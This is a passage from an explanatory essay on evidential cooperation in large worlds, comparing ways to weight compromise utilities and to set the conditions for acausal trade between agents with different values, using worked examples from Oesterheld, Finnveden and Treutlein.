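He leaves open whether the baseline is a world without any compromise or what an agent should expect if it alone stayed out. He also thinks gains should probably be proportional to the resources each value system's supporters contribute. Otherwise, an agent whose values are already well represented might gain nothing by joining.

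Knowledge can even make it impossible to find suitable weights. In another of Oesterheld's cake games, three players can send cake to one another:

| Player | Owns | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one strawberry cake, one vanilla | vanilla twice as much as strawberry |
| 2 | three vanilla cakes | strawberry four times as much as vanilla |
| 3 | one strawberry cake | both equally |

All three players would be better off if player 1 got one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 got the other strawberry cake, and player 3 got the other two vanilla cakes. But maximising a weighted sum gives all the strawberry cake to whichever player adds most to the sum by eating it, and does the same with the vanilla. With two flavours and three players, at least one player gets nothing, unless there is a tie, in which case the sum doesn't determine who gets the cake. So once the players know who owns what,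 no set of weights reliably benefits all three.

### Variance normalisation

One way to set weights is variance normalisation, which rescales every agent's utility function to have the same variance (the average squared distance of its values from their mean) and then adds the functions up. An agent for whom little is usually at stake thus gets a larger weight.

On day two, each cake lover could get 0, 1, 1.2 or 2.2 portions, depending on which buttons they both press. If all combinations are equally likely, the variance is 0.61 for the strawberry lover and 2.44 for the vanilla lover, who gets twice as much utility from each portion. Doubling the strawberry lover's utilities quadruples its variance and makes the two variances equal, so variance normalisation gives the day-two weights. On day one, when either flavour might come up, the agents' variances are already equal, and so are their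 weights.

The method thus supports either compromise, depending on which possibilities one includes. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) distinguishes narrow methods from broad ones. Narrow methods make the variances equal within each decision. Broad methods make them equal across all the decisions an agent might face, weighted by each decision's probability.

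MacAskill and colleagues prefer broad methods for two reasons. Narrow methods can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A when the options come up in pairs. They also can't account for a decision mattering more to one side than to the other. Whether to tell a lie may be a minor question for a utilitarian and a serious one for a Kantian, but a narrow method treats the stakes as equal. Similarly, the vanilla lover has more at stake when the machine makes vanilla, and a narrow method removes that difference.

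A broad method still needs probabilities for the various decisions. MacAskill and colleagues recommend using the agent's fundamental prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before any evidence. If the agent used its current probabilities instead, the exchange rate would change as it learned more, and it could choose an option while knowing it would later regret the choice. In the cake case, a prior that treats the two flavours alike gives the day-one weights on both days.

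Their main subject, though, is a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to give each theory an equal say. A theory that loses out can't refuse to take part, whereas an agent in ECL can, so Treutlein rejects variance normalisation. In one of his examples, player 1 can give up 1 unit to provide player 2 with 3. Player 2 can't help player 1 in return, because its only alternative to what it would do anyway reduces its own utility by 1 unit and player 1's by 3. The players' utilities have equal variances, so maximising the normalised sum still requires player 1 to give up the unit.

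Treutlein holds that everyone must expect to gain from a compromise, including updateless agents, since they also have prior beliefs about whether they will gain. The day-one cake compromise is compatible with this requirement because both agents expected to gain from it before they knew the flavour. An updateless agent judges a compromise by its prior. If player 1 had thought itself equally likely to end up in either position, it might have accepted an arrangement that it would refuse once it knew its position.

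### A common unit

An agent's utility function represents its preferences among gambles. Multiplying all the utilities by 100 leaves those preferences unchanged, so the agent's choices don't determine the size of its units. But the scale affects the result when different agents' utilities are added together. Harsanyi's observer behind the veil therefore can't calculate her prospects until she has decided how one person's unit compares with another's.

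An example of Treutlein's shows how much can depend on this. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each can divide their units between Alice's aims and Bob's. Alice gains 1 unit of utility for every unit either person spends on her aims. Bob's returns diminish, so when either person spends *x* units on his aims, he gains √(2*x*) units of utility from that person's spending. The table gives the results of different rules, with Bob's utility on its original scale throughout.

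| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 10 | 3.16 |
| Maximise the sum, counting Bob's utility once | 14 | 2 |
| Maximise the sum, counting Bob's utility three times | 6 | 6 |
| Maximise the product of their gains | 11.3 | 3.85 |

If they add up the utilities as they stand, Bob does worse than he would alone. If they first multiply his utilities by three, which leaves his preferences unchanged, Alice does worse.

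The cake lovers avoid this problem because they are symmetrical. Their preferences are the same with the flavours exchanged, and on day one they have the same prospects, so there is no reason to count one agent's units for more. They also do not have to compare units to see that the day-one compromise is better in advance, because each can tell by its own standards that an expected 2.2 units is better than 1.8.

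Few real value systems mirror each other this closely, so the common unit of utility would usually have to come from something else. One common approach is range normalisation, which sets every agent's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. Oesterheld objects that this can leave some agents worse off than they would be without a compromise. If a millionaire and a beggar give both their preferences equal weight, the millionaire devotes half her resources to the beggar and gets very little back. The problem can also arise between agents with equal resources. Suppose one agent cares mostly about a state of the world that can rarely be attained, while another divides states into good and bad. Most decisions can raise the second agent's utility from 0 to 1 but can barely affect the first agent's, so the compromise nearly always favours the second.

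Armstrong's *Gains from trade* (2013) suggests a unit of utility that takes power into account. An agent's utility is 0 if there is no deal, and 1 if the agent controls all the other's decisions. He imagines a galactic republic bargaining with a slug that may own one leaf. Controlling the slug would gain the republic at most a leaf, so one leaf counts as a full unit for the republic. For the slug, a full unit is the resources of a galaxy. The republic's wishes therefore dominate the sum, as one might expect given the difference in power.

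The rule gives strange results when the parties are nearly equal, as a commenter on the post points out. Suppose Alice and Carol both value resources linearly, and Alice has slightly more. Control of Carol's resources is worth slightly less to Alice than control of Alice's is to Carol, so scaling both values to 1 magnifies Alice's utility more, and she gets everything. If Carol had slightly more instead, she would get everything.

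No proposed unit is generally accepted. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), Armstrong says his work on the question with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord in a certain sense failed. His *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019) interprets several methods as measuring what an agent would pay for control of a decision, but notes that variance normalisation doesn't seem to fit this interpretation. MacAskill and colleagues still tentatively conclude that variance normalisation is the best of the statistical methods they compare, because it follows from reasonable assumptions on both of their formal accounts of equal say.

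The Nash bargaining solution, from bargaining theory, doesn't need a common unit. It selects the outcome that maximises the product of the agents' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Multiplying Bob's utilities by 100 multiplies every product by 100, so the same outcome still has the largest product. That outcome is the last row of the table, in which both Alice and Bob gain. Treutlein favours this solution partly because several sets of plausible axioms lead to it. Agents who can't communicate need a rule that they might all find independently, and a simple, well-supported rule seems a likely candidate.

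But the Nash solution also depends on the standpoint. In the cake machine case, the day-one solution gives all the cake to whoever prefers the flavour, because this yields the largest product of expected gains. The day-two solution is the swap, because the strawberry lover can no longer gain from giving its cake away.

### How far the weights would move in practice

Oesterheld doubts that the difference between the standpoints would matter much in ECL. To change the weights considerably, agents would need broad and reliable knowledge of the decisions their partners face throughout the universe and how those decisions affect different values. An agent that loses from a compromise locally may still gain from it elsewhere. Much may also depend on unanswered questions, such as whether it is possible to create universes in a laboratory or whether fundamental physics involves suffering. In Treutlein's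 model, the compromise is likewise assumed to be fixed, which he considers plausible if agents can commit themselves or never learn enough to change their assessment.

The cake machine can be extended to show how much an agent would have to learn. The original agents care only about the cake they eat themselves, so the flavour of one machine settles the matter for them. Suppose instead that there are a great many machines, each shared by a strawberry lover and a vanilla lover, and that a strawberry lover cares how much strawberry lovers everywhere get from them. Its average result per machine then depends on how many of the machines make vanilla:

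| Share of machines making vanilla | No compromise | Swap | Day-one weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 1.68 | 1.76 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |

The strawberry lover does best under the day-one weights as long as fewer than 62.5 per cent of the machines make vanilla. Up to about 71 per cent, it still does better under them than without a compromise. It learns very little about the overall share from finding that its own machine makes vanilla, so it has little reason to change the weights. This supports Oesterheld's view in cases of local bad luck.

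But an agent may know something about its prospects everywhere because it knows what it values. Oesterheld's agent, which cares mostly about a state that can hardly ever be attained, doesn't have to survey other civilisations to know that partners will seldom be able to help it much. Another of his examples is an agent that wants a particular theorem proved at least once somewhere and doesn't care about further proofs. In a universe with vast numbers of civilisations, somebody else has probably proved it already, so partners could do almost nothing for this agent.

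Gloor lists several ways value systems can differ in their prospects. Some are rarer than others, some are harder to benefit, and some are so unusual that few partners would think of them. He imagines two value systems, Straightforwardism and Complicatedism. Straightforwardists want much the same things as most other agents, so they benefit whenever someone supports a popular cause. Complicatedists get little from popular causes and depend on partners who notice the occasional chance to help them.

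Weights chosen to equalise gains, given current knowledge, protect the Complicatedists. In Gloor's sketch of the ideal procedure, one first weights each value system by how common and influential its supporters are. One then predicts what partners would do with those weights and how much each value system would get, and adjusts the weights until the gains are roughly equal. This raises the weight of a value system that is hard to benefit, so that partners act on the rare opportunities to do a lot for it. But a value system with few supporters receives a smaller total, because the procedure takes account of their number, though they also contribute less.

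An updateless compromise would make the same adjustment based on what agents knew at some earlier point. If they didn't yet know which values would be hard to benefit, Complicatedism would get no extra weight for that difficulty, and more effort would go to values that are easy to benefit. Complicatedists would then be in much the same position as the strawberry lover with a vanilla machine, except that they may expect to do badly almost everywhere.

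Armstrong's argument for accepting such risks depends heavily on the agent not knowing which side of a deal it will be on. If deals are worth ½ to one party and −¼ to the other, an agent that is equally likely to be on either side gains ⅛ on average by accepting them all, and nothing by refusing them. Commenters on *Gains from trade* replied that most agents have a rough idea of where they stand compared with their likely partners. Armstrong answered that he was assuming maximum ignorance, and that an agent with a better idea of what it faced could look for a bargaining rule that suited it.

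Such shopping around also weakens the evidence ECL relies on. If a Straightforwardist accepts day-one weights because it expects to benefit from them, its choice is little evidence of what Complicatedists will do, since they don't share that reason. Oesterheld likewise argues that agents who accept range normalisation because it favours them learn little about the choices of those it harms.

Oesterheld's prediction that the weights will be stable is therefore more convincing when agents learn about their local circumstances than when they learn about their own values. He allows that some information could shift the weights significantly. He calls such information potentially harmful and recommends persuading agents to become updateless before they come across it. That may be feasible for a discovery in physics, but it is harder to see how it would work for an agent's values, since an agent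 usually has some idea of what it wants by the time it can think about updatelessness.

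## Which agents are partners once you know your own values

An agent that judges from the updated standpoint already knows its own values, and it helps another agent only if it expects those values to do better if it helps than if it doesn't. This depends on how much helping sets back those values and on how much more help for them it should expect if it helps.

### The threshold for two agents

Oesterheld calculates the threshold for two agents who can each either give the other a benefit *b* or keep a smaller reward *c*. Let P(C|C) be the probability that the other agent cooperates given that one cooperates oneself, and P(C|D) the probability that it cooperates given that one defects. A cooperator expects P(C|C) × *b*. A defector expects P(C|D) × *b* + *c*, because she keeps her reward and may still receive the benefit. She should therefore cooperate if

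*b* > *c* / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)).

The difference in the denominator is her evidential influence on the other agent. If the two always choose alike, her influence is 1, and any benefit larger than the cost is enough. If each is 80 per cent likely to do whatever the other does, her influence is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the benefit must exceed 5/3 of the cost. Giving up $3 then makes sense only if the other agent gets more than $5. If her influence is 0.1, the benefit must be more than ten times the cost.

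Being a partner is thus a matter of degree. An agent has reason to help a close counterpart even when the help is inefficient, but a distant one only when the help does a lot of good and requires little sacrifice. Oesterheld isn't sure that this holds in larger networks. He wonders whether cooperators would cluster by how strongly they correlate, especially if agents with the same values correlate most.

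His two agents face identical choices, while Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* considers agents whose choices differ. Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, Bob can send Alice any amount of money, and each one's cooperation makes the other's 50 percentage points more likely. Alice expects to gain if Bob's part of the deal is to send more than $2, because her cooperation raises the amount she expects to receive by only half of that transfer. Bob expects to gain if he has to send less than $2.50. A transfer of $2.33 gives each of them an expected gain of about 17 cents.

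Finnveden calls the ratio between what the recipient gains and what the giver loses the giver's leverage. Alice's is 5 and Bob's is 1. For each agent to gain, its influence on the other, multiplied by what it would receive and divided by what it would give up, must exceed 1. If one of them can give more or less as needed, they can adjust the terms until both conditions hold, provided that the product of the two exceeds 1:

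(Alice's influence on Bob) × (Bob's influence on Alice) × (Alice's leverage) × (Bob's leverage) > 1.

Here the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25, so a deal exists. The agents don't need a common unit of utility to check this, because the calculation divides Alice's gains by her own losses and Bob's by his. They may still need one to decide which possible deal is fair.

### What changes when there are many of each

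In Finnveden's next example, Alice wants only paperclips and Bob wants only staples. For $6, Alice can make one paperclip or six staples, while Bob can make one paperclip or one staple. Alice's leverage is 6 and Bob's is 1. If each has an influence of 10 percentage points on the other, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, so they have no deal to make.

Now suppose the universe contains a vast number of agents in Alice's situation (clippers) and a vast number in Bob's (staplers). Alice's choice is evidence about the other clippers too, and Finnveden assumes that her influence on each of them is 20 percentage points, compared with 10 on each stapler. The staplers likewise have more influence on one another than on clippers. Alice's own paperclip hardly matters any more. If she joins a deal, its main cost to her values is that many other clippers probably join as well and make fewer paperclips.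 The benefit is that more staplers join and make paperclips. A deal now exists if

(product of the influences across groups) / (product of the influences within groups) × (product of the leverages) > 1.

The left-hand side is (0.1 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.2) × 6 × 1 = 1.5, so clippers and staplers can trade after all.

Suppose there are a billion clippers and a billion staplers, each with $6 to spend. Under one possible deal, each clipper spends 40 per cent of its money on staples and each stapler spends everything on paperclips. A clipper who follows the deal should expect 200 million more clippers to follow it, who together make 80 million fewer paperclips, and 100 million more staplers, who make 100 million, for a net gain of 20 million paperclips. A stapler who follows it should expect its fellow staplers to make 200 million fewer staples and the clippers to make 240 million more. If everyone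 complies, there are 1.6 billion paperclips and 2.4 billion staples, compared with a billion of each without the deal.

Under the deal, clippers have to spend between a third and half of their money on staples. If they spent less, staplers would expect to lose from the deal, and if they spent more, clippers would.

Dividing every influence in the example by 1,000 would reduce the clipper's expected gain from 20 million paperclips to 20,000, which is still a gain. In a large enough world, only relative influence matters, meaning an agent's influence on those with other values compared with its influence on those who share its own. This qualifies the argument that a tiny influence is enough if there are enough agents. Large numbers make an agent's own sacrifice negligible, but not the total sacrifice of everyone who shares its values, because that total also grows with the size of the universe.

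The sizes of the groups also cancel out. If there were ten times as many clippers as staplers, each clipper could give a tenth as much. This assumes that both sides agree on the numbers, but they may disagree if each takes its own existence as evidence that its values are common. Finnveden also assumes that all clippers are in the same situation as each other, that the same is true of staplers, and that everyone knows this. He is optimistic that cooperation could still work if their situations varied considerably, although fair deals would be harder to find.

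If relative influence is the same on both sides, the leverage that each side needs is its inverse:

| Influence on agents with other values, relative to influence on one's own kind | Leverage each side needs, if both have the same |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1 |
| 0.5 | more than 2 |
| 0.1 | more than 10 |
| 0.01 | more than 100 |

Finnveden expects relative influence to be below 1, because agents should usually have more influence on those who resemble them. An exception could be an evidential reasoner whose own group consists mostly of causal reasoners. Her choice may give her more evidence about another group that reasons evidentially than about her own. But members of that group would doubt their influence on hers for the same reason, so he thinks the product of the two relative influences should still be below 1, though he hasn't proved it.

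### Do agents with different values reason alike?

The number of partners an updated agent has therefore depends largely on whether its reasoning is tied to its values. Oesterheld thinks the two are largely independent, because one decision theory can serve all kinds of goals. He imagines a donation game for sadists, in which the prizes are hours spent torturing a victim. If the players reason alike, each gets more of what she wants when all cooperate, so the argument for cooperating applies to them as to anyone else. Defecting would be the moral choice because it means less torture, but a decision theory that serves the agent's own goals gives a sadist no reason to care about that.

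He also considers the opposite worry, that rational agents might all discover the same moral truths and so have nothing to trade. He replies that several decision theories can lead agents to superrational cooperation, so they need not have found the correct one, let alone the correct morality. He adds that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik agree about the importance of non-causal reasoning but have very different values.

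This shows that agents with different values *can* reason alike. Trade also depends on how often they do so compared with agents who have the same values. Oesterheld accepts that values and ways of deciding may be correlated in practice, but thinks the correlation is very unlikely to be strong enough to make cooperation much less important.

DiGiovanni thinks it plausibly is that strong. He applies his doubts to humans and early AI systems at least, and probably to advanced superintelligences as well. Jim, who worked on the question during a research fellowship in 2022, sets out an argument of this kind in an essay written the following year:

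1. If two agents' decisions are linked, the likeliest reason is a shared origin, such as common genes, experiences or architecture.
2. An origin that links their decisions probably also has a large influence on what they value.
3. So the agents whose decisions are linked to one's own are not a representative sample of the universe's evidential cooperators. Their values are unusually close to one's own.

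Jim supports the first premise by listing what a link requires. The agents need compatible decision theories, which Oesterheld emphasises. They must also process information similarly enough to reach the same beliefs about whether they are linked, and the information they receive must be compatible. A person's conclusion may depend on her mood or on who told her about the problem. Jim imagines Alice, after lunch, playing one prisoner's dilemma against herself before lunch and another against a superrational agent chosen at random from the universe. Most people would bet that her decision is linked to her earlier self's. Similarly, when two animals look and behave alike, common ancestry is usually a better explanation than separate evolution towards the same form.

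Jim thinks that any partners with different values would also be hard to identify. They would have to come from one of the few histories that produce minds linked to Alice's, and she can't predict what those histories would lead them to want. Jim accepts that she should cooperate in theory, but concludes that in practice she would do best to go on pursuing her own values. (Jim published the essay later, with a note that it had seemed wrong or under-argued in places and that DiGiovanni made the same case better.)

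Part of this argument is weaker in a large world. If links between decisions are so fragile that a change of mood can break them, Alice also has less influence on agents who share her values, so her relative influence on the two groups may not change. The objection works only if links between agents with different values are weaker than links between agents who share values.

The lunch example suggests that they are weaker, but it compares two single opponents, whereas Finnveden's condition uses average influence over whole groups. Most agents who share Alice's values might be strangers to her too. Suppose her influence is 50 percentage points on near-copies and 0.1 points on everyone else. If one in a thousand agents with her values is a near-copy, her average influence on agents with her values is about 0.15 points, and her relative influence is about two thirds. If one in ten is a near-copy,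 the average is about 5 points and her relative influence falls to 0.02. An agent with simple, widespread values would therefore tend to have more partners than one whose values hardly anyone but its near-copies shares.

Agents with shared origins can also have different values. Yudkowsky and Tomasik are both human and have read many of the same arguments, but they want different things. If human values vary this much, some of the agents who reason most like a given person may be suitable partners.

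Jim's premises give good reason to expect relative influence below 1, but no way to tell whether it is closer to 0.5 or 0.01. At 0.5, there could be plenty of trade, because an agent could often do others twice as much good as it gave up. At 0.01, trade would be worthwhile only in exceptional cases.

### Choosing a procedure

Clippers and staplers also do different things when they cooperate, so it isn't obvious why Alice's decision to make staples should be evidence that Bob will make paperclips. Finnveden answers by describing the choice more abstractly. Deciding how to decide is itself an action, and agents in very different circumstances can face that decision in much the same form.

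The procedure he proposes is to look for a joint policy, which gives every agent a part to play, and then to carry out one's own part. The policy has to meet three conditions:

- The agent expects its values to do better if it follows the procedure than if it simply pursues them, given how much more likely this makes others to follow it.
- Every other agent expects the same for its own values, given the influence that it believes it has.
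- The policy is easy for agents to settle on independently. For instance, it leaves no mutual gains unused by the participants' own estimates, divides the gains fairly, and either stands out as the natural choice or still works if others arrive at a slightly different one.

If nobody has any influence, everyone who follows the procedure pursues their own values. An agent that applies it correctly therefore expects to lose nothing compared with pursuing its own values from the start. The argument for using the procedure doesn't depend on whether an agent values paperclips or staples, so a clipper and a stapler could both adopt it for the same reason.

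It matters that the reasons really are the same. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who would like everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". If he adopts it because it benefits him, he should expect a player called Dana to make an exception for Dana. An abstract procedure avoids this problem only if agents don't adjust it to suit themselves.

Abstraction also doesn't fully resolve Jim's objection. Clippers and staplers could face the same abstract choice and still tend to approach it differently, if their origins shaped both their values and their habits of thought.

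Finnveden lists several flaws in his argument. It is neat when the agents know one another's beliefs, but real agents would be guessing wildly about what others believe, and about what others believe about them. It's also unclear whether a person's rough attempt at the procedure is evidence about agents who can carry out a far more sophisticated version, particularly if they would change it a lot on reflection. His analysis considers only two options, following the procedure or pursuing one's own values, but agents could also look for a different deal that suits them better, perhaps one that leaves somebody out.

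### Partners who cannot repay you

Oesterheld argues that an agent shouldn't leave others out just because they are unable to help it. On the donation ladder, a player gives to the player below and hopes that the player above gives to her. The same reasoning applies to groups with different values. Suppose a first group can help only a second, the second only a third, and the third only the first. If we extend Finnveden's calculation to this ring, each group needs the same leverage as in a two-way trade, provided that the groups can adjust how much they give. With a relative influence of 0.5, the leverage must still be above 2.

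One of Oesterheld's examples is Luca, who cares mainly about conscious experience and believes that ordinary computation can't produce it. He thinks there are universes that a computer could fully simulate, and that their inhabitants are not conscious, so nothing they do matters to him. But they can reason about cooperation, and they may care about what happens in his universe. Luca has found ways to serve their values with little sacrifice. Oesterheld says he should use them, because doing so makes it more likely that other agents, including some he cannot help, will serve his values.

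Knowledge of other agents can also be one-sided. Oesterheld imagines universes whose laws are so simple that their inhabitants see no reason to believe in any other universes, and so cooperate only with one another. The inhabitants of more complicated universes do believe in the simple ones and could serve the values of those who live there. He thinks they should, because there may be agents who could help them even though they know nothing about those agents' values and so can't serve them in return.

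A partner does need values that distant agents can serve. Oesterheld lists five conditions:

- She cares about the state of the world, and not only about her own actions or state of mind.
- She cares about regions where other cooperators might live.
- Others can work out her values in enough detail.
- They have the means to serve those values.
- Everyone is better off if all of them cooperate.

Someone whose only aim is never to tell a lie herself fails the first condition, because no honesty elsewhere in the universe helps her.

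Oesterheld excludes only agents who don't cooperate for evidential reasons, because an agent's decision to help is no evidence about what they will do. Excluding them is also safe, because every evidential cooperator knows that others who adopt the same rule won't exclude her. It does no harm if some help reaches the excluded agents by accident, provided that cooperating is still worthwhile. Any stricter rule is risky. If an agent helps only those who can help it in return, it should expect similar reasoners to do the same, including those who could have helped it but whom it can't help.

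Finnveden has a game in which a stricter rule seems to pay. Three players, *i*, *j* and *k*, each have a button:

| Button | *i* | *j* | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *i* presses | −$1 | +$3 | −$1 |
| *j* presses | +$3 | −$1 | −$1 |
| *k* presses | +$1 | +$1 | −$1 |
| All three press | +$3 | +$3 | −$3 |

The players can also send money to one another. If only *i* and *j* press, they get $2 each and *k* loses $2. If all three press, they have $3 in total, so no set of transfers can leave *i* and *j* with at least $2 each and *k* with no loss. Taken literally, Finnveden's procedure should find a deal that benefits everyone, such as $1 each. But *i* can reason that if it cooperates with *j* and ignores *k*, *j* will probably do the same, and that this is all *i* needs. Finnveden thinks *i* and *j* are more likely to cooperate without *k*, unless a wider setting gives the players reason to treat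 one another fairly.

Oesterheld's warning has little effect on *i* and *j*, because they know that they are not *k*. Even then, *k* might have a reason to press if it thinks that *i* and *j* will cooperate whatever it does, but that pressing is evidence that they will send it some money, reducing its loss from $2 to $1.50. Finnveden doesn't know whether that belief would be reasonable or how to build it into a general procedure. Comparing everyone cooperating with nobody cooperating is the wrong test for *k*, which would be delighted if nobody cooperated.

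### One policy, judged before values are known

The result changes if the players judge a joint policy before they know their roles. With an equal chance of being *i*, *j* or *k*, and perfect correlation, a player expects 67 cents if only *i* and *j* press and $1 if all three do. She would therefore include *k*, even though whoever turns out to be *k* then loses $3 unless the others compensate her.

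Clippers and staplers can take the same step back. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be either and values a paperclip and a staple equally. There are again a billion of each, and influence is 20 percentage points within groups and 10 across them. The table shows what the agent should expect from three policies, in millions of paperclips if it is a clipper and millions of staples if it is a stapler.

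| Policy | If a clipper | If a stapler | Average beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clippers give 40%, staplers give everything | +20 | +40 | +30 |
| Both give everything | −100 | +400 | +150 |
| Clippers give everything, staplers give nothing | −200 | +600 | +200 |

An updated clipper accepts only the first policy. An updateless agent prefers the third, under which clippers make only staples and get no paperclips in return. An updated clipper's partners are the agents whose values it can serve as part of a deal that benefits its own values. From the updateless standpoint, a clipper may also have to serve values whose supporters do nothing for it, because it might have had those values itself.

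Cooperation can also survive with weaker influence across groups. The updated agents can make a deal only if their relative influence exceeds about 0.41 (the square root of 1/6). Before agents know their values, the third policy is worthwhile if relative influence exceeds 1/6, or about 0.17. The 1/6 threshold depends on the exchange rate between staples and paperclips, which the updated agents don't need.

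Taking the earlier standpoint doesn't by itself create influence. In the isolated pair, each agent has an influence of 10 percentage points on the other. If Alice's role is to make six staples and Bob's is to give nothing, whoever turns out to be Alice loses one paperclip and whoever turns out to be Bob can expect only 0.6 extra staples, so the policy loses on average. If agents with different values have no influence on one another, none of these deals is worth making from either standpoint.

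Judging a joint policy in advance might still make agents with different values decide more alike. If clippers and staplers all ask which policy looks best from the same starting point, they carry out the same calculation, and a clipper's compliance could be as good evidence about staplers as about other clippers. That requires them to accept the result when it goes against them. A stapler gives up nothing by endorsing the third policy, so its endorsement is evidence about clippers only if it would have made the sacrifice as a clipper. The clippers know what they want and what they will lose under the policy, which gives them a reason to refuse that the staplers lack.

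## What your own values tell you about how common other values are

The clippers and staplers could find a deal partly because they agreed on how many of each there were. Real agents have to estimate how common other values are, and their own values are one of the few pieces of evidence they have. If some process produced an agent that wants paperclips, similar processes elsewhere have probably produced more such agents. An agent that takes this into account will usually think its own values are more common than it would have before learning what they were. Agents with other values will do the same, so the two sides end up with different estimates.

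### A lottery over types

Treutlein models these estimates with a lottery. Each player is a separate universe with a civilisation that can take part in ECL, and the lottery gives each player a type, meaning its values and empirical situation. All players know the odds, which are their common prior, but each sees only its own result. A player of type *t* then works out *p*(*t′*|*t*), the probability that any given other player has type *t′*.

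Harsanyi (1967) introduced the device in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* to stop an infinite regress. What one player does depends on what she thinks the other wants, on what she thinks he thinks she wants, and so on. If everyone's beliefs come from the same lottery, a single probability distribution determines them all.

Treutlein also assumes that the value created in one universe doesn't depend on what happens in the others. This suits someone who wants the largest total of well-being, but not someone who cares about average well-being across all universes. With *n* players, the expected utility of a player of type *t* is

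(what it produces for itself) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t′*|*t*) × (what a player of type *t′* produces for type *t*),

where the sum runs over all types, including *t*. When *n* is large, the player's own contribution hardly matters. (An exception might be a universe with about as many types as players, where each player could expect few others to share its type however large *n* is.) A compromise therefore benefits type *t* if

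Σ *p*(*t′*|*t*) × (gain from each player of type *t′*) > *p*(*t*|*t*) × (loss from each player of type *t*),

where the sum now covers only the other types. If a player is certain that everyone shares its type, the left-hand side is zero. It would then have nobody to trade with, and any sacrifice would be a pure loss.

Group sizes cancel out of Finnveden's condition for a deal as long as everyone agrees on them, so believing that one type is rare does not by itself prevent trade. They don't cancel if clippers think that three quarters of agents are clippers while staplers think that three quarters are staplers. Each side then expects to have three agents for every agent on the other side, so it needs each agent on the other side to provide more than three times as much as each of its own agents gives up. The product in Finnveden's condition is therefore divided by nine. In his example, it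 falls from 1.5 to 0.17, below the 1 that a deal requires.

Doubts about whether other agents reason as you do enter Treutlein's model in the same way. Suppose a clipper thinks that half of all agents are staplers, and that all clippers but only a third of staplers are evidential cooperators. It should accept the same terms as it would if a quarter of agents were staplers and every agent cooperated.

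### The double decrease

Treutlein considers a case with two types of agent, clippers and staplers, and diminishing returns. Each agent has one unit of resources to divide between paperclips and staples. The value of what it makes of each is the square root of the resources it uses, so using four times as much produces only twice the value. Both types are equally likely in the prior, but agents of the same type cluster, so each agent assigns probability *q* to another agent being of the other type and 1 − *q* to it being of the same type.

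If every agent spends a share *s* of its resources on the other type's values, each can expect, per agent,

(1 − *q*)√(1 − *s*) + *q*√*s*,

compared with 1 − *q* if nobody compromises. The best share is

*s* = *q*² / (*q*² + (1 − *q*)²),

which gives each agent √(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²). The Nash bargaining solution picks the same point, because the two types mirror each other. (Treutlein's version of the formula gives the share of expected utility that comes from the other type. With square-root returns this equals the share of resources.)

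| *q* | Share spent on the other type | Gain over no compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Treutlein calls this a "double decrease", a name he takes from Armstrong. As *q* falls, a clipper expects fewer staplers, and each stapler does less for it. When *q* is small, halving it halves the expected number of staplers and roughly halves the value each provides, so the gain falls to about a quarter.

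Agents have to reduce their help in this way to keep the deal worthwhile. If they kept to an equal split at *q* = 1/4, each could expect 0.71, less than the 0.75 it would get with no compromise. An equal split benefits them only if *q* is above about 0.29.

Some trade remains worthwhile however small *q* is, because the first bit of help takes so little from the helper. A clipper that diverts 1 per cent of its resources to staples loses half a per cent of the value of its paperclips, but produces a tenth of the staple value it could have produced with all its resources.

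The size of the decrease depends on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein also considers logarithmic returns, which Eric Drexler used in a scenario he called "Paretotopia". Each agent has *r* units of resources, and the value of what it makes is the logarithm of the number of units it spends, so a single unit is worth nothing. Agents then spend a share *q* on the other type's values, not something closer to *q*². His formulas give these gains:

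| *q* | Square-root returns | Logarithmic, *r* = 100 | Logarithmic, *r* = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

With a billion units, a clipper that gives away a quarter of its resources loses about 1.4 per cent of the value of its paperclips. The staples it makes are worth 93 per cent as much as if it had used all its resources on them. Because agents lose so little by helping, they can provide help worth almost as much when they expect fewer partners, and the gain from trade falls roughly in line with *q*. So an agent that thinks its values are fairly common needn't conclude that trade is negligible. To judge the gain, it also has to know how fast returns diminish, for its partners' values as well as its own.

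### The same deal before the lottery

Economists have long known that how good an agreement is can depend on when one judges it. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency that differ partly in the stage at which one evaluates people's welfare. Treutlein uses the interim stage, when each player knows its own type but nobody else's, which is the updated standpoint. The updateless standpoint is the *ex ante* stage, before the lottery, when a player judges a plan by the average of the types' expected utilities, weighted by the types' prior probabilities.

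With *q* = 1/4, the best plan on this average is still to spend 10 per cent on the other type rather than half, even though a player is equally likely to become a clipper or a stapler. Of all pairs of players, three eighths are both clippers, three eighths are both staplers, and a quarter are mixed. A player that doesn't yet know its type can therefore work out that, whatever it becomes, three quarters of the others will want the same thing. The prior already includes this clustering, so a player that learns its type should still spend the same amount on the other type.

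The agreement between the two standpoints depends on the symmetry of the example. Suppose that in some common unit, staplers get three times as much value as clippers from the same resources. The terms of the Nash solution stay at 10 per cent each, because it ignores changes of scale, but the average now favours staplers:

| Plan | Clippers spend on staples | Staplers spend on paperclips | Result for clippers | Result for staplers | Average in the common unit |
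|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 0% | 0% | – | – | 1.50 |
| Nash solution | 10% | 10% | +5% | +5% | 1.58 |
| Best average | 50% | 1% | −26% | +23% | 1.66 |

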